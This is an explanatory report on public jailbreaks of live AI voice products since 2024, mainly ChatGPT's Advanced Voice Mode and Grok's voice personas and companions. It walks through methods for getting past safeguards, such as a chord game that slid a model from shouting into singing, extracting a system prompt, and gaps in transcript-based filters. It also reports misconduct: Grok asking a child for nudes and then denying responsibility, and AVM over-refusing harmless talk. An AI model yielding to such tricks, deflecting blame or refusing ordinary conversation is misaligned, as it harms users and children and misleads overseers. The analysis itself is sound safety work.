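# Public jailbreaks of real-time AI voice modes since 2024

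## How live voice products work and what counts as breaking their safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to produce output its developer's rules forbid and its safeguards are meant to block. The first chatbot jailbreaks were typed. Since 2024, people have also tried them aloud in real-time voice modes, which let a person and an AI system talk with little delay, much as on a phone call. OpenAI offers a voice mode in ChatGPT, Google in Gemini and xAI in Grok. Soon after the first of these products appeared, users began posting recordings of the systems breaking their developers' rules.

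OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week. That count includes people who only dictate messages, so the number who hold live conversations must be smaller.

To judge what a recording shows, a listener needs to know what the developer had allowed and which safeguards could have acted. The second depends on how the product works.

### One request, three designs

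Suppose a user asks a phone's voice assistant to sing the chorus of a new hit in the singer's own voice, and the developer forbids both reproducing copyrighted lyrics and imitating real people. A transcript of the reply would show the lyrics but not the imitation, because it records only the words.

The oldest design is the cascaded pipeline, a chain of separate models. ChatGPT's first voice feature, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date to September 25, 2023, worked this way. A speech-to-text model transcribed the request, a language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud.

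A developer can add a safeguard at each step of this chain. A classifier, a model that sorts material into allowed and disallowed, can flag the transcript of the request as it would a typed message. Training and the system prompt then shape the language model's answer. In training, the developer taught the model to decline certain requests, and the system prompt is a set of hidden instructions from the developer that the model receives before the user speaks. If the model writes out the chorus anyway, another classifier can check the whole reply and replace it with a refusal before any audio is generated. The imitation fails because ChatGPT's first voice feature had only five voices, none of them a pop star's.

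Cascaded systems add delay and lose information. OpenAI describes the replies of its own cascaded system as slow and stilted. A plain transcript drops the speaker's tone, accent and laughter, so a safeguard that works from the transcript can't use them. For the same reason, a user can't sway the language model by tone of voice.

Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), the ChatGPT feature that OpenAI first released in mid-2024, replaced the chain with a speech-to-speech model, a single model that takes in audio and produces audio directly. On the day AVM was replaced, the programmer Simon Willison noted that it ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 flagship (Willison, 2026). AVM still worked in turns, treating a silence as the end of the request and then answering. A pause for thought or background noise could make it answer too early.

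When a model generates sound directly, the song request no longer passes through separate text stages where it can be checked. The safeguards rely more on training and the system prompt, because these act before the model makes any sound. The developer can still check text, for instance by running speech recognition on both sides of the call and passing the transcript to a classifier. That would catch the lyrics, but not the imitation of a voice. Imitation is possible because the model has no built-in restriction to a short menu of voices, so the output audio itself needs a check. AVM had one at launch. Wccftech's *OpenAI Rolls Out Advanced Voice Mode For ChatGPT Plus Users* described a built-in system that blocked any output not matching four preset voices, along with filters for copyrighted content.

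GPT-Live, which became ChatGPT's default in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time instead of taking turns. Many times a second, the model decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live hands it to a second model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026), an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the two models share the conversation's context but run separately. It also notes that full-duplex speech models were not new. The research lab Kyutai had introduced one, Moshi, in 2024.

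Here the model might begin to decline the song request, then change course mid-sentence when the user talks over it to ask for just the first line. Or it might pass the search for the lyrics to GPT-5.5, whose safety training then shapes what comes back. A check that waits for a complete request and a complete reply has little to work with, so the checks have to run during the conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for the launch, these checks can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken warning, put support resources on the screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

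Checks like these are system-level safeguards, which sit outside the model. They can still work when the model fails, so evidence of a model failure doesn't prove that the whole product failed. Some enforcement also happens after the call, when the developer reviews abuse and acts against an account, so a recording of the call won't show it.

### Why a spoken reply cannot be taken back

In a typed chat, if a classifier flags an answer late, the app can still remove it from the screen so the user can't read the rest. Once a voice app has played a word aloud, the user has heard it and may have recorded it on a second phone.

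A developer can hold the audio back until a check has cleared it, but this adds to the delay that a live voice product is supposed to remove. If the check runs behind playback instead, some words escape before the cut. In a hypothetical case, a voice speaking 150 words a minute would get through five words before a check running two seconds behind could stop it. A late interruption therefore protects well against long forbidden output, such as a detailed set of instructions, but hardly at all against short output, such as a slur. A clip that breaks off abruptly may also show a safeguard that worked slowly, though a casual listener would conclude that there was none.

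The three designs leave different amounts of time for such a check. With a cascaded pipeline, the developer can check the whole reply as text if they accept the delay. A turn-based speech-to-speech model can generate audio faster than the phone plays it, so a classifier can check audio that hasn't played yet. A full-duplex model presumably leaves less time, because the user's next word may change what the model should say, and audio prepared far in advance would be wasted. It is hard to tell how much less time GPT-Live leaves, because *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* lists latency measurements among the things OpenAI has not disclosed.

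### Launch dates

- July 30, 2024: OpenAI opened AVM to a small group of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024) quotes the company's announcement of that day, and Axios (2024) reported that OpenAI hoped to reach all subscribers by the fall.
- August 13, 2024: Google launched Gemini Live for subscribers to its paid Advanced plan, as announced by the Google vice president Hsiao (2024), in *Gemini makes your mobile device a powerful AI assistant*.
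- September 24, 2024: OpenAI announced the wide release of AVM to all Plus and Team subscribers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* notes that the European Union, the United Kingdom and four other European countries still had to wait.
- February 2025: xAI added a voice mode to its Grok app.
- July 8, 2026: OpenAI released GPT-Live, with a smaller "mini" version as the default for free users.
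- October 15, 2026: OpenAI began rolling out GPT-Live-1.1, by the date in its release notes.

The date of a ChatGPT recording is a good first clue to the model behind it, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI kept the older voice modes available when it released GPT-Live. GPT-Live also launched without video or screen sharing, which gave some users a reason to stay with AVM, so a clip from late July 2026 could come from either.

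### Four things that press reports call a jailbreak

A museum might lend visitors a talking guide for its murder-mystery tour and instruct the guide never to reveal the ending.

- A visitor wraps the question in a game, and the guide names the murderer. This is a jailbreak in the proper sense, because a user has defeated a safeguard.
- The museum offers a "grumpy pirate" voice. A visitor selects it, and the guide calls his shoes ridiculous. This is a permitted persona, a personality supplied by the developer whose crude, sexual or extreme speech is intentional, and it has done what the museum built it to do.
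- Halfway through a sentence about a vase, the guide starts to hum something like an advertising jingle. Nobody asked for it. The model has misbehaved unprompted.
- A prankster writes a line in the online guestbook telling the guide to announce that the café has closed. The next visitor asks the guide to read out some comments, and the guide makes the false announcement. A third party has planted an instruction, and the assistant has followed it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

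Only the murder-mystery case is a jailbreak, but the others have also occurred in real products. For the month of April 2025, ChatGPT had a deliberately irreverent personality named "Monday", in voice and text. In June 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its voice mode still produced, on rare occasions, unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish or background music. Someone who heard a clip of either without this context could easily mistake it for a jailbreak. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by the security company SafeBreach, showed that instructions planted in messages from outsiders could make Gemini's voice assistant act against its owner's interests. Google confirmed on November 14, 2025 that it had mitigated the problem.

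The cases differ in who gets hurt and in what would fix them. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the system and is often the only person listening. With a planted instruction, the user is the victim, and training the model to refuse rude requests from its user does not help. A permitted persona that offends people may require a different product decision or no change. Unprompted noises are a defect for engineers to fix.

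Crude language alone isn't enough to show a jailbreak; the output must go beyond what the persona's maker intended. The museum allowed the grumpy pirate's insults, but if a user goads it into naming the murderer, that is a jailbreak. Real cases can be harder to classify, especially with Grok, which has offered voice personalities that xAI designed to be vulgar or sexual.

A museum would probably build its guide on another company's model, which would make the guide subject to both the museum's rules and the model maker's. OpenAI sells access to its voice models for this purpose. It added GPT-Live-1 to the models on sale on September 10, 2026, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) offered outside developers more control over how their voice agents speak and act. Naming the murderer breaks only the museum's rule, while giving a recipe for a poison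 might break both sets of rules. A spoiled mystery tour is therefore not a failure of the model maker's safety training.

A recording can leave out the facts needed to judge whether a safeguard was broken. By its wide release in September 2024, AVM accepted custom instructions, which users type into the settings to shape how ChatGPT talks, and it could draw on memory from earlier conversations. A user could write an instruction to sound furious, start a call, and film what looks like an unprompted outburst. The recording would also omit anything the user said before filming began.

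### What different kinds of evidence can show

Recordings posted by users can show that a product gave a certain output at least once, if the clip is genuine and uncut. Tests by reporters, watchdog groups and testing companies can show whether someone trying to break a named product in a given period succeeded, and by what general approach. Controlled experiments can show what makes a safeguard fail, because researchers change one thing, such as whether a request arrives as speech or text, and hold the rest fixed. Developers' disclosures can show which safeguards exist and how a company scores itself on tests it chose.

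Many of the tests and experiments report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output. If 12 attempts out of 50 succeed, the ASR is 24 percent. The figure depends heavily on which attempts were included and how many tries each request got. If a trick works 5 percent of the time and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of twenty tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A persistent user therefore has a good chance of recording a successful jailbreak of a system that blocks the trick 95 percent of the time, and the clip won't show the failed tries.

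Developers also rely on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. GPT-Live's red teamers tested the model's training with the system-level safeguards switched off, so their results apply to the model rather than the product people use.

None of these measures captures prevalence, which is how often something happens in ordinary use rather than in a test built from hard cases. In the GPT-Live card, OpenAI says it built one set of tests around real conversations that AVM had handled badly, and it warns that the scores do not reflect rates in real usage. OpenAI also says its monitoring lets it measure prevalence, but the card gives no figure for it.

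## User recordings from ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in 2024

OpenAI finished the wide release of AVM on September 25, 2024, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, reproduced in Windows Central (2024). Within days, the press had reported on two recordings of AVM performing songs. In one, AVM and an engineer named AJ Smith sing the Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby" as a duet. In the other, posted on September 27 by a pseudonymous X user called Pliny the Liberator, AVM performs "WAP", a sexually explicit 2020 hit by Cardi B and Megan Thee Stallion.

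Neither performance was likely to get anyone hurt. They count as jailbreaks because OpenAI had told the model not to sing.

### The ban on singing

OpenAI had demonstrated in May 2024 that the model could sing. Beebom's tester remembered the demonstration and asked the released product for a lullaby, and it answered, "I can't sing or hum" (*I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*). When asked for an opera or a rhyme, it answered, "I can't produce music." On the day the rollout finished, a subscriber listed the lack of singing among the product's limitations in the OpenAI forum thread *Advanced voice mode released 09252024* (2024).

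OpenAI had disclosed the restriction a month and a half earlier in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for the model behind AVM. The company wrote that it had instructed the model "to not sing at all" during the feature's limited first release. It presented this as a copyright measure, alongside training the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material and using filters to detect and block music in the output. A ban on all singing is a blunt way to protect copyright because it also covers songs that nobody owns, but it presumably spared OpenAI from having to work out during a live call whether a tune was protected.

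That document covers only the limited release. The evidence for the wide release is a leak that Pliny posted on September 25 and presented as AVM's system prompt. *The Mask Comes Off* (2024), an issue of the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, reprinted it in full. The line on singing reads "Do not sing or hum." Nearby lines forbid flirtatious or romantic language and impressions of public figures, even if the user asks for either. Other lines allow the model to use regional accents and dialects, and instruct it to change the way it speaks if the user asks, until the user wants it to stop.

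Pliny warned that the text could be wrong or incomplete, because a model that seems to recite its instructions may be making them up. King of Computer Media's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode system prompt allegedly leaked* (2024) reports that Pliny checked the text by extracting it with different techniques in several new chats. According to the article, this is persuasive because ChatGPT can't remember one chat in the next. But AVM had memory by then, and the leaked text describes a tool for storing information across conversations. A model could also invent the same plausible text more than once.

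The product's behavior is better support for the leaked text. When AVM refused a request from Beebom's tester, it used the same two verbs as the leaked line, "sing or hum". It also refused to imitate Morgan Freeman and David Attenborough but would do Chicago, Scottish and Indian accents, which fits the leaked rules. The match on the model's knowledge cutoff is weaker, because the leaked text and Beebom both gave October 2023 but the subscriber on OpenAI's forum gave April 2023. The exact wording of the prompt therefore remains unconfirmed, but there is little reason to doubt that the ban existed.

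### The "Eleanor Rigby" duet

Smith, an AI architect at the financial data company S&P Global, explained his method to the technology site Ars Technica, and Futurism (2024) repeated his account. He proposed a game in which he would play "the four pop chords", a sequence that fits many hit songs, and ChatGPT would shout out songs for him to sing over them. At first ChatGPT only shouted along, but after they had gone back and forth for a while, it began to sing along.

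Each step of the game is close to something the model was allowed to do. Naming songs that fit a chord sequence is music trivia. Shouting is a change in speaking style, which the model should make on request according to the leaked prompt. Shouting the words in time with a singer is nearly a performance, but it is still speech. After that, only the pitch has to change, and this can happen without anyone asking for it. In his published account, Smith doesn't mention asking the model to sing. A direct request for a lullaby is easier for the model to recognize and refuse because its wording is almost the same as the ban's.

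This kind of drift is plausible because GPT-4o is autoregressive, meaning it produces its output piece by piece, and everything earlier in the conversation influences each new piece. The ban on singing was a single short line at the start. After several rounds of the game, most of the recent material would have been chords, shouted lyrics and a man singing, which makes more singing a likely continuation. This is an inference from the model's design, and Smith's recording can't confirm it.

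A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Advanced Voice Mode Limited* described a similar shift from speech to the sound it stood for, but without a recording. To make his wife laugh, he had AVM tell an ordinary story with a "beep" in places that made it sound naughty. At first the voice pronounced the word "beep", but after a few times it produced a real tone instead, with no new request.

The duet may also have happened because of the sound rather than the game. OpenAI had seen anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor audio quality and interruptions made the model's safety behavior less reliable. Smith was playing an instrument, and he and the model were probably making noise at the same time. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to play the same game without an instrument, and then make a plain request for a song over the same chords. If only the game worked, the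 framing would be the likely cause.

Futurism's account also leaves open where the lyrics came from. If the model supplied lines of "Eleanor Rigby" that Smith hadn't yet sung, it reproduced copyrighted text from its training, which OpenAI had trained it to refuse to do. It may instead have repeated words it had just heard from him. The ban on singing applied in both cases.

It isn't clear that Smith meant to break a rule. Futurism presents the game as a trick for getting around the ban, but the remarks it quotes make him sound more pleasantly surprised. He called the session "such a unique experience" even before the singing started. The duet is a jailbreak whatever he intended, but it is close to unprompted misbehavior because the model took the last step by itself.

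### The "WAP" recording and its list of broken rules

Pliny's recording used Maple, one of AVM's nine preset voices, which his post described as rapping "WAP" in the style of Nicki Minaj. Futurism read this as a mistake about whose song it is, but Pliny may equally have meant that he had asked for an impression of Minaj. That would explain why he also wrote that the model had impersonated a public figure.

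Smith told a reporter how he did it, but Pliny's post does not explain his method. Futurism guessed that he used "some crafty prompting" and wrote to ask him, but had no answer to print. The published account does not show whether he used a game, a role, a typed instruction or something else, so the clip is of limited use for understanding technique, even though its output went much further than Smith's.

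Pliny listed seven things the model had to do to produce the clip but did not give a method. The table compares each one with the prompt he had leaked two days earlier and with the restrictions in OpenAI's system card.

| Pliny's item | Leaked system prompt | OpenAI's system card |
|---|---|---|
| Sing | Ban | Ban during the limited release; filter for music |
| Impersonate a public figure | Ban, even on request | Only preset voices allowed |
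| Give copyrighted lyrics | No mention | Training to refuse |
| Moan | Ban on flirtatious or romantic language | Restriction on erotic speech |
| Swear | No mention | No specific rule |
| Make sound effects | No mention | No specific rule, apart from music |
| "Race-swap" the voice | Permission for accents and dialects | Only preset voices allowed |

Only singing and impersonation break a plain prohibition in the leaked prompt, and the singing is debatable because Pliny's own post calls it rapping. The lyrics break a separate rule that OpenAI had published. Moaning probably falls under the restriction on erotic speech. Neither document clearly bans swearing or sound effects. Beebom's tester got whispers, laughter and growls from AVM just by asking for a more engaging children's story, so sound effects as such were part of the product. The list is better read as what one user thought OpenAI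 wouldn't want than as seven proven violations.

"Race-swapping" is the hardest item to classify. Futurism described the recording as "a crude and uncomfortable imitation of a Black accent." The leaked prompt allows accents, and a ban would have been odd in a product that people use for language practice. A mocking imitation of a group's speech can still be offensive, but that depends on how the voice performs it, which a general rule about accents doesn't capture.

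OpenAI also had a classifier that was supposed to block any voice other than the presets. In the company's internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation. If the classifier was running on September 27 and worked that well, the recorded performance must have stayed close enough to Maple's own voice to pass, and the model was imitating a manner of speaking without copying anyone's voice. Otherwise, the classifier missed it. It is unclear from Futurism's description which of these happened. The difference matters for the person imitated because listeners can usually tell a bad impression from the real performer, while a copied voice could be used to deceive them.

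The sexual content may have been easier to elicit. The system card describes a check that transcribes the user's request and blocks the reply if the transcript contains erotic or violent language. A request that names "WAP" by its initials contains no explicit word. The company also checked transcripts of the model's output, but the system card's summary limits that blocking to certain high-severity categories, which may not cover the lyrics of a chart hit. Pliny's request is unknown, so this explanation is a guess.

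### Screams, accents and glitches

Singing drew the most attention, but other strange recordings circulated in the same period, and most of them are weaker evidence of a jailbreak.

In September 2024 a TikTok user posted a clip of ChatGPT screaming. According to Al-Sibai's *It Turns Out ChatGPT's Voice Mode Can Scream*, the user first asked whether it could scream like a human being, and it declined, explaining that it was "just text-based". The user got past the refusal simply by asking again. Told to try, ChatGPT let out a short yowl, and when asked for a longer one, it cheerfully obliged.

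The first reply may have been a wrong answer about what the product could do, rather than a safeguard that later gave way under pressure, because the leaked prompt contains no rule against screaming. The clip also may not show AVM. The article refers only to ChatGPT's "voice mode", which could mean the older cascaded feature. That feature was text-based in the relevant sense, and a text-to-speech model can make a startling noise when given a written-out scream.

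AVM's limits on accents seem to have changed. In *ChatGPT advanced voice mode can attempt Spanish with a Russian accent*, Willison wrote that AVM might refuse to sing "unless you jailbreak it" but would readily try accents. He had it play a California brown pelican who spoke only Spanish, with a thick Russian accent. But in *Advanced Voice Mode Limited*, a user complained that a "Russian mob accent" had worked at first and was later blocked completely. The complaint includes no recording, and the words "Russian mob" might have triggered a refusal that "Russian" alone would not. If the complaint is accurate, viewers need to know a recording's date to tell whether its accent broke a rule.

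Some clips just show bugs. TechRadar's *ChatGPT started speaking like a demon mid-conversation* reports on a Reddit user's AVM conversation in which an audio fault made the Sol voice sound demonic. Another user, in the *Advanced Voice Mode Limited* thread, heard what sounded like his own voice at the end of a reply, agreeing with the model in words he had never spoken. He wondered whether a stranger was listening in. A more likely explanation is a fault OpenAI had already disclosed, in which the model in rare cases imitated the user's voice unprompted.

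The day after OpenAI released GPT-Live, AVM's successor, in July 2026, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* covered a clip by Husk, a TikTok user who regularly tests ChatGPT's voice modes. He gave the new model a simple request, and it got it wrong. Clips like his embarrass the developer and spread for much the same reasons as the singing did, but they show the model making a mistake rather than producing forbidden output.

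### How serious the outputs were

Swearing, moaning and the crude accent are mainly breaches of taste. Their harm depends on who is listening, and an adult who asked for them has little reason to object. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because the spoken form "may be more evocative or harmful" than the same content in writing. Its ban on flirtation followed a public reaction to its May 2024 demonstration, where the voice's laughing, teasing manner drew immediate comparisons to *Her*, the 2013 film about a man's romance with an AI system (WVXU, 2024).

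Copyright and likeness rules protect people outside the conversation. The songwriters behind "Eleanor Rigby" and "WAP" have an interest in who performs their lyrics, and Nicki Minaj has an interest in who imitates her. One amateurish clip does little damage, but the risk for OpenAI was a product that would sing any song on request for millions of subscribers. Although an offensive accent would seem worse than a lullaby to most people, that risk helps explain why the company banned singing outright and left accents alone.

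The most serious category is help with violence, crime or self-harm, such as OpenAI's example of a voice giving instructions for an illegal activity. Public recordings of AVM giving such help appear to be rare. None of the recordings described here contains any, and press coverage of the first weeks focused on songs and odd noises.

The record is limited, however, and recordings of dangerous instructions would be scarce even if such failures occurred. A song is funny and immediately recognizable, whereas instructions for making a weapon aren't entertaining, and most viewers couldn't tell whether they would work. Posting them could also get the user's account closed, and a responsible news outlet wouldn't reprint them. The lack of such clips is therefore only weak evidence that AVM refused these requests. OpenAI's tests provide somewhat better evidence, because refusals that the model had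 learned for text mostly carried over to speech.

The songs also aren't evidence that the same method could produce more harmful output. The ban on singing for the wide release seems to have rested largely on an instruction in the system prompt, with filters behind it. Refusals of dangerous requests came from training, and OpenAI checked transcripts of both sides of the conversation for harmful content. A game that slides from shouting into singing changes how the words sound, but getting a recipe for a poison requires different words, which show up in a transcript.

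### What one recording can prove

If Smith's recording is genuine, it shows that AVM could sing part of "Eleanor Rigby" with a user in late September 2024. That one example is enough to refute a claim that the product couldn't sing or that OpenAI's safeguards always stopped it from singing.

A viral recording gives almost no information about how often the method worked. Suppose that 200,000 subscribers each tried once to get the model to sing, and it complied once in every 20,000 tries. Ten people would then have a genuine recording, and one of those might go viral. If the model had complied half the time, 100,000 people would have a recording, and the viral one could look exactly the same. People usually post only their successes, so a clip could appear at nearly any success rate above zero. A controlled study such as *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024) can report a rate because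 researchers count the failures too.

A clip can leave out typed messages, as well as custom instructions and anything said before filming began. A user in *Advanced Voice Mode Limited* pointed out that it had become possible to type a prompt into a chat and then switch to AVM in the same chat. Someone watching the resulting clip could mistake a typed jailbreak for a spoken one. This would undermine any conclusion about voice in particular, because the spoken part might have contributed nothing.

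Editing can remove a refusal, and it can also hide that a safeguard stopped the reply a few seconds after the clip ends. A long, unbroken recording that begins with a new chat and a view of the settings would be much stronger evidence that no refusal was cut. A shared conversation would also help. Users in the same thread noted that OpenAI had added sharing to Advanced Voice Mode after the first posts there, and that the chat history let them replay what the voice had said.

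By these standards, Smith's case is better documented than Pliny's. Smith gave his real name and employer, answered a reporter's questions and described a method that other people could try. Pliny's recording contains more striking output, but viewers can't repeat it from the published account. His reputation for jailbreaks makes the recording more believable but less representative, since few subscribers would have his skill or patience.

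Other users complained that AVM refused far too much. In the forum thread *Frustration with Over-Censorship in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode*, one user reported a guidelines warning every minute or two while talking about science, AI and Roman emperors, and another said that AVM flagged ordinary German words. In *My guidelines wont let me talk about that/ BUG*, a user described a different voice breaking into normal conversation to say that its guidelines wouldn't allow the topic, after which the usual voice apologized for the bug. Others reported the same trouble with physics and coding. The change of voice suggests that a system-level safeguard was interrupting, not the model itself. These complaints are unverified and have the same selection problem as the clips, since people rarely post about calls that went well. But they make it hard to read the "WAP" recording as a sign that the safeguards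 were simply loose, because the same product seems to have blocked harmless talk for some users while letting an explicit song through for another.

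## Grok's voice personalities and what users got from them

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its Grok 3 model a voice mode that could swear, shout and moan. The heise online article *Grok 3 offers voice mode especially for phone sex and conspiracy stories* attributed this to Musk's goal that the company build in few or no guardrails.

### The February 2025 menu

At launch, voice mode required a Premium+ or SuperGrok subscription and worked only in the iOS app. *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition* (The Decoder) described the personalities subscribers could choose from. Storyteller, Meditation and Professor sound harmless. Others included Unlicensed Therapist and Conspiracy, which talked about Sasquatch and alien abductions. "Sexy", which xAI labeled 18+, imitated a phone sex operator. "Unhinged" swore at users and humiliated them by default, and Fortune (2025)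 described its responses as intentionally offensive. Users could also create their own characters.

According to The Decoder, the personalities all shared one voice. A listener can't tell by ear which one is speaking in a clip, and has to rely on the screen or the word of whoever posted it. An insult would suggest a malfunction if it came from Professor, but not if it came from Unhinged, since subscribers pay for a personality that insults them. xAI's intent is even harder to determine with a custom character, because the user wrote some of the instructions.

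### Riley Goodside's recording

The AI researcher Riley Goodside posted a recording of Grok's Unhinged personality on February 24, 2025. He kept interrupting Grok's replies to ask it to yell louder. Eventually it let out what his post called "an inhuman 30-second scream", then insulted him and hung up.

Grok's scream was roughly what Goodside had been asking for, since his caption indicates that the interruptions were requests for more volume. The insult also fit the persona. TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point* reproduces the caption but presents the exchange as an assistant growing frustrated with the interruptions and snapping. The hang-up is harder to explain, but it was more likely part of the persona than a safeguard like GPT-Live's ability to end a call, because Goodside had asked for nothing dangerous.

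Goodside used a permitted persona, so this was not a jailbreak. xAI had built Unhinged to abuse its users, and he selected it and asked it to shout. A jailbreak would have had to produce something that xAI forbids even in that mode, presumably something like usable instructions for a weapon.

A livestream by stableronaldo is a less clear case. Spilled.gg's *stableronaldo demos Grok Unhinged mode causing AI to output racist slurs* reports that he switched on Unhinged and that Grok then produced racist slurs and explicit sexual content out loud. The sexual content fits what xAI was offering, but its promise of offensive speech doesn't make clear whether racial abuse was included. Still, he seems to have done little more than turn on a setting, which is closer to using a permitted persona than to a jailbreak. He could have broken the streaming platform's own rules without bypassing any of xAI's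 safeguards.

### Ani, Rudi and the "unlocked" level

In July 2025 xAI added animated companions that users could talk to by voice or text. Ani is an anime-style young woman who flirts. Rudi is a red panda who tells children's stories and has a foul-mouthed alter ego called Bad Rudi. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* described them as a feature for paying subscribers, but Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* found them free in the iOS app.

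Users soon posted that they had "unlocked" a more sexual Ani. KOCPC, a technology site, reproduced a Japanese user's post of July 14, 2025 saying that Ani's underwear was now available. The user thought this required an affection meter reading of at least five, and that sending one blunt pick-up line after another raised the meter.

The Japanese user had found a fast way to play the game as xAI designed it, since the company had built the lingerie, the meter and the link between them. The method resembles a jailbreak in that it uses a verbal trick to reach a hidden state. Conger reported in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, for the New York Times, that users unlock racier content as they progress through "levels" of conversation, and that they earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams.

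A user who talks Ani into explicit speech before reaching the required level gets around a limit, but that limit doesn't protect anybody. The levels delay something xAI wants adult users to reach, and reward them for staying. Skipping ahead might slightly reduce engagement. A prompt that got Ani to produce material xAI withholds at every level would be a jailbreak, but none of the "unlocking" posts described here shows one.

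Users also met little resistance when they steered Ani toward sex. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes xAI's instructions for the character, which include "be explicit and initiate" and, after enough engagement, "go full Literotica", a reference to a website for erotic stories. The Tom's Guide reporter tried bland small talk and got innuendo back, whether he answered with enthusiasm or hardly at all. He could get Ani onto other subjects, including the merits of $5,000 clown shoes, by ignoring the flirting, but this took more persistence than steering the conversation toward sex.

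Ani may still have broken one of Apple's rules. 9to5Mac compared the companion with the App Store's guideline against "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and cited a test in which the journalist Casey Newton found that Ani would readily describe virtual sex. If the guideline applied, xAI was violating it, and users who chatted with Ani had not bypassed any safeguard.

### The exposed persona instructions

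In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed the instructions behind many of its characters, including a doctor, a therapist, a conspiracy theorist and Ani. The conspiracy theorist's instructions call for an "ELEVATED and WILD voice" and describe someone who spends a lot of time on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and watches videos from Infowars, a conspiracy outlet. The character says things most people would call lunacy but must "sincerely believe" them, and should keep the user engaged with follow-up questions. MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* quotes instructions, written in capital letters, for a comedian to be unhinged and come up with insane ideas, several of them sexual.

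The Grok prompts that 404 Media found on xAI's own website are better evidence of a developer's intentions than the leaked AVM prompt, which Pliny got out of a model that might have made some of it up. xAI had also made a point of being open about Grok's main system prompts. In February, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, told them xAI had reverted it and that he was glad "we're keeping the prompts open", Fortune reported.

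It is less certain which of the exposed instructions were in use. Social Media Today described the conspiracist and the comedian as bots in development, but Grok's voice mode had offered subscribers similar characters, Conspiracy and Unhinged, since February. Those characters may or may not have used the exact text that was exposed.

If someone posts a clip of Grok insisting that a secret cabal runs the world, a viewer who hasn't seen the instructions for its personalities might suspect a jailbreak or an ordinary factual error. The instructions suggest that the user most likely selected the conspiracist personality. The claim is still false and could harm a listener who takes it seriously, but in that case no safeguard has failed.

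The quoted passages include instructions for what the characters should do but few limits, so it is hard to judge whether Bad Rudi behaved as intended. The Christian Post reported that the panda told X users and NBC News reporters that it wanted to bomb banks and spike a town's water supply, and invited users to join a gang. Inbox.lv described it as a character programmed to insult people in a graphic or vulgar way. The violent fantasies might be an extension of that intended behavior, or they might be something xAI would have blocked if it had thought of it. These accounts don't describe Bad Rudi giving practical help with an attack.

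### Children's settings and age checks

xAI had stated limits for keeping sexual material from children, but users reported that the safeguards failed. Grok's guidelines set a minimum age of 13 and required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. The app had a Kids Mode and a separate setting for "not safe for work" (NSFW) content.

Within days of the companions' launch, an X user reported that they could still interact with Ani in Kids Mode after turning NSFW off, according to The Christian Post. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's AI company is releasing a new version of its chatbot* repeated the complaint and added that Kids Mode did filter Bad Rudi more strictly. Several outlets repeated the claim about Ani, but they may all have relied on the same few posts. The reports establish that Ani was available in Kids Mode, which is itself a problem in a children's setting,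 but they don't show that the character was as explicit there as in the adult setting.

The evidence on age checks is firmer, because LBC, a British radio station, tested Ani's. It required only a year of birth, which a child could set to anything. Ani then kept developing a relationship with users who claimed to be under 13, so a child could tell it the truth and get the same treatment without having to get around even this weak safeguard. Grok's website didn't ask for an age at all when Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* assessed it in January 2026.

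On July 20, 2025, Musk announced "Baby Grok", an app for child-friendly content. According to The Daily Beast's *Prolific Procreator Elon Musk Announces AI App for Kids*, users had found that switching between the companions' NSFW and kids' settings had little effect. A separate app would at least have given children a menu that didn't include Ani, one of those companions.

### Grok in a family's Tesla

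Tesla began putting Grok in its US cars in the summer of 2025 and made it available to Canadian drivers in October. That month Farah Nasser, a former broadcaster in Toronto, was driving with her 12-year-old son and two 10-year-old girls. The boy switched Grok to a voice called "Gork", which the menu described as a "lazy male", and the children discussed whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was the better soccer player. Nasser said Grok then asked her son to send nudes.

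She was driving and didn't record the remark. According to BroBible's *‘WARNING Parents’: Kids Debate Messi Vs. Ronaldo In A Tesla*, she then parked, sent the children inside, and filmed herself trying to get Grok to repeat it. Grok called her a weirdo and blamed an "evil twin" for the earlier conversation. When she asked what it had wanted the children to send, it replied, "A nude, probably." When she pointed out that it had been talking to children, it denied responsibility and later suggested it had meant a newt.

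Grok's answers are poor evidence of what it had said earlier, because a model playing a joker might well have given the same reply to a leading question even if it had never made the first remark. The only evidence for the remark itself is Nasser's account, which is specific and which she gave immediately afterward. The video does show Gork talking crudely about sex, with the NSFW setting off if Nasser reported her settings correctly.

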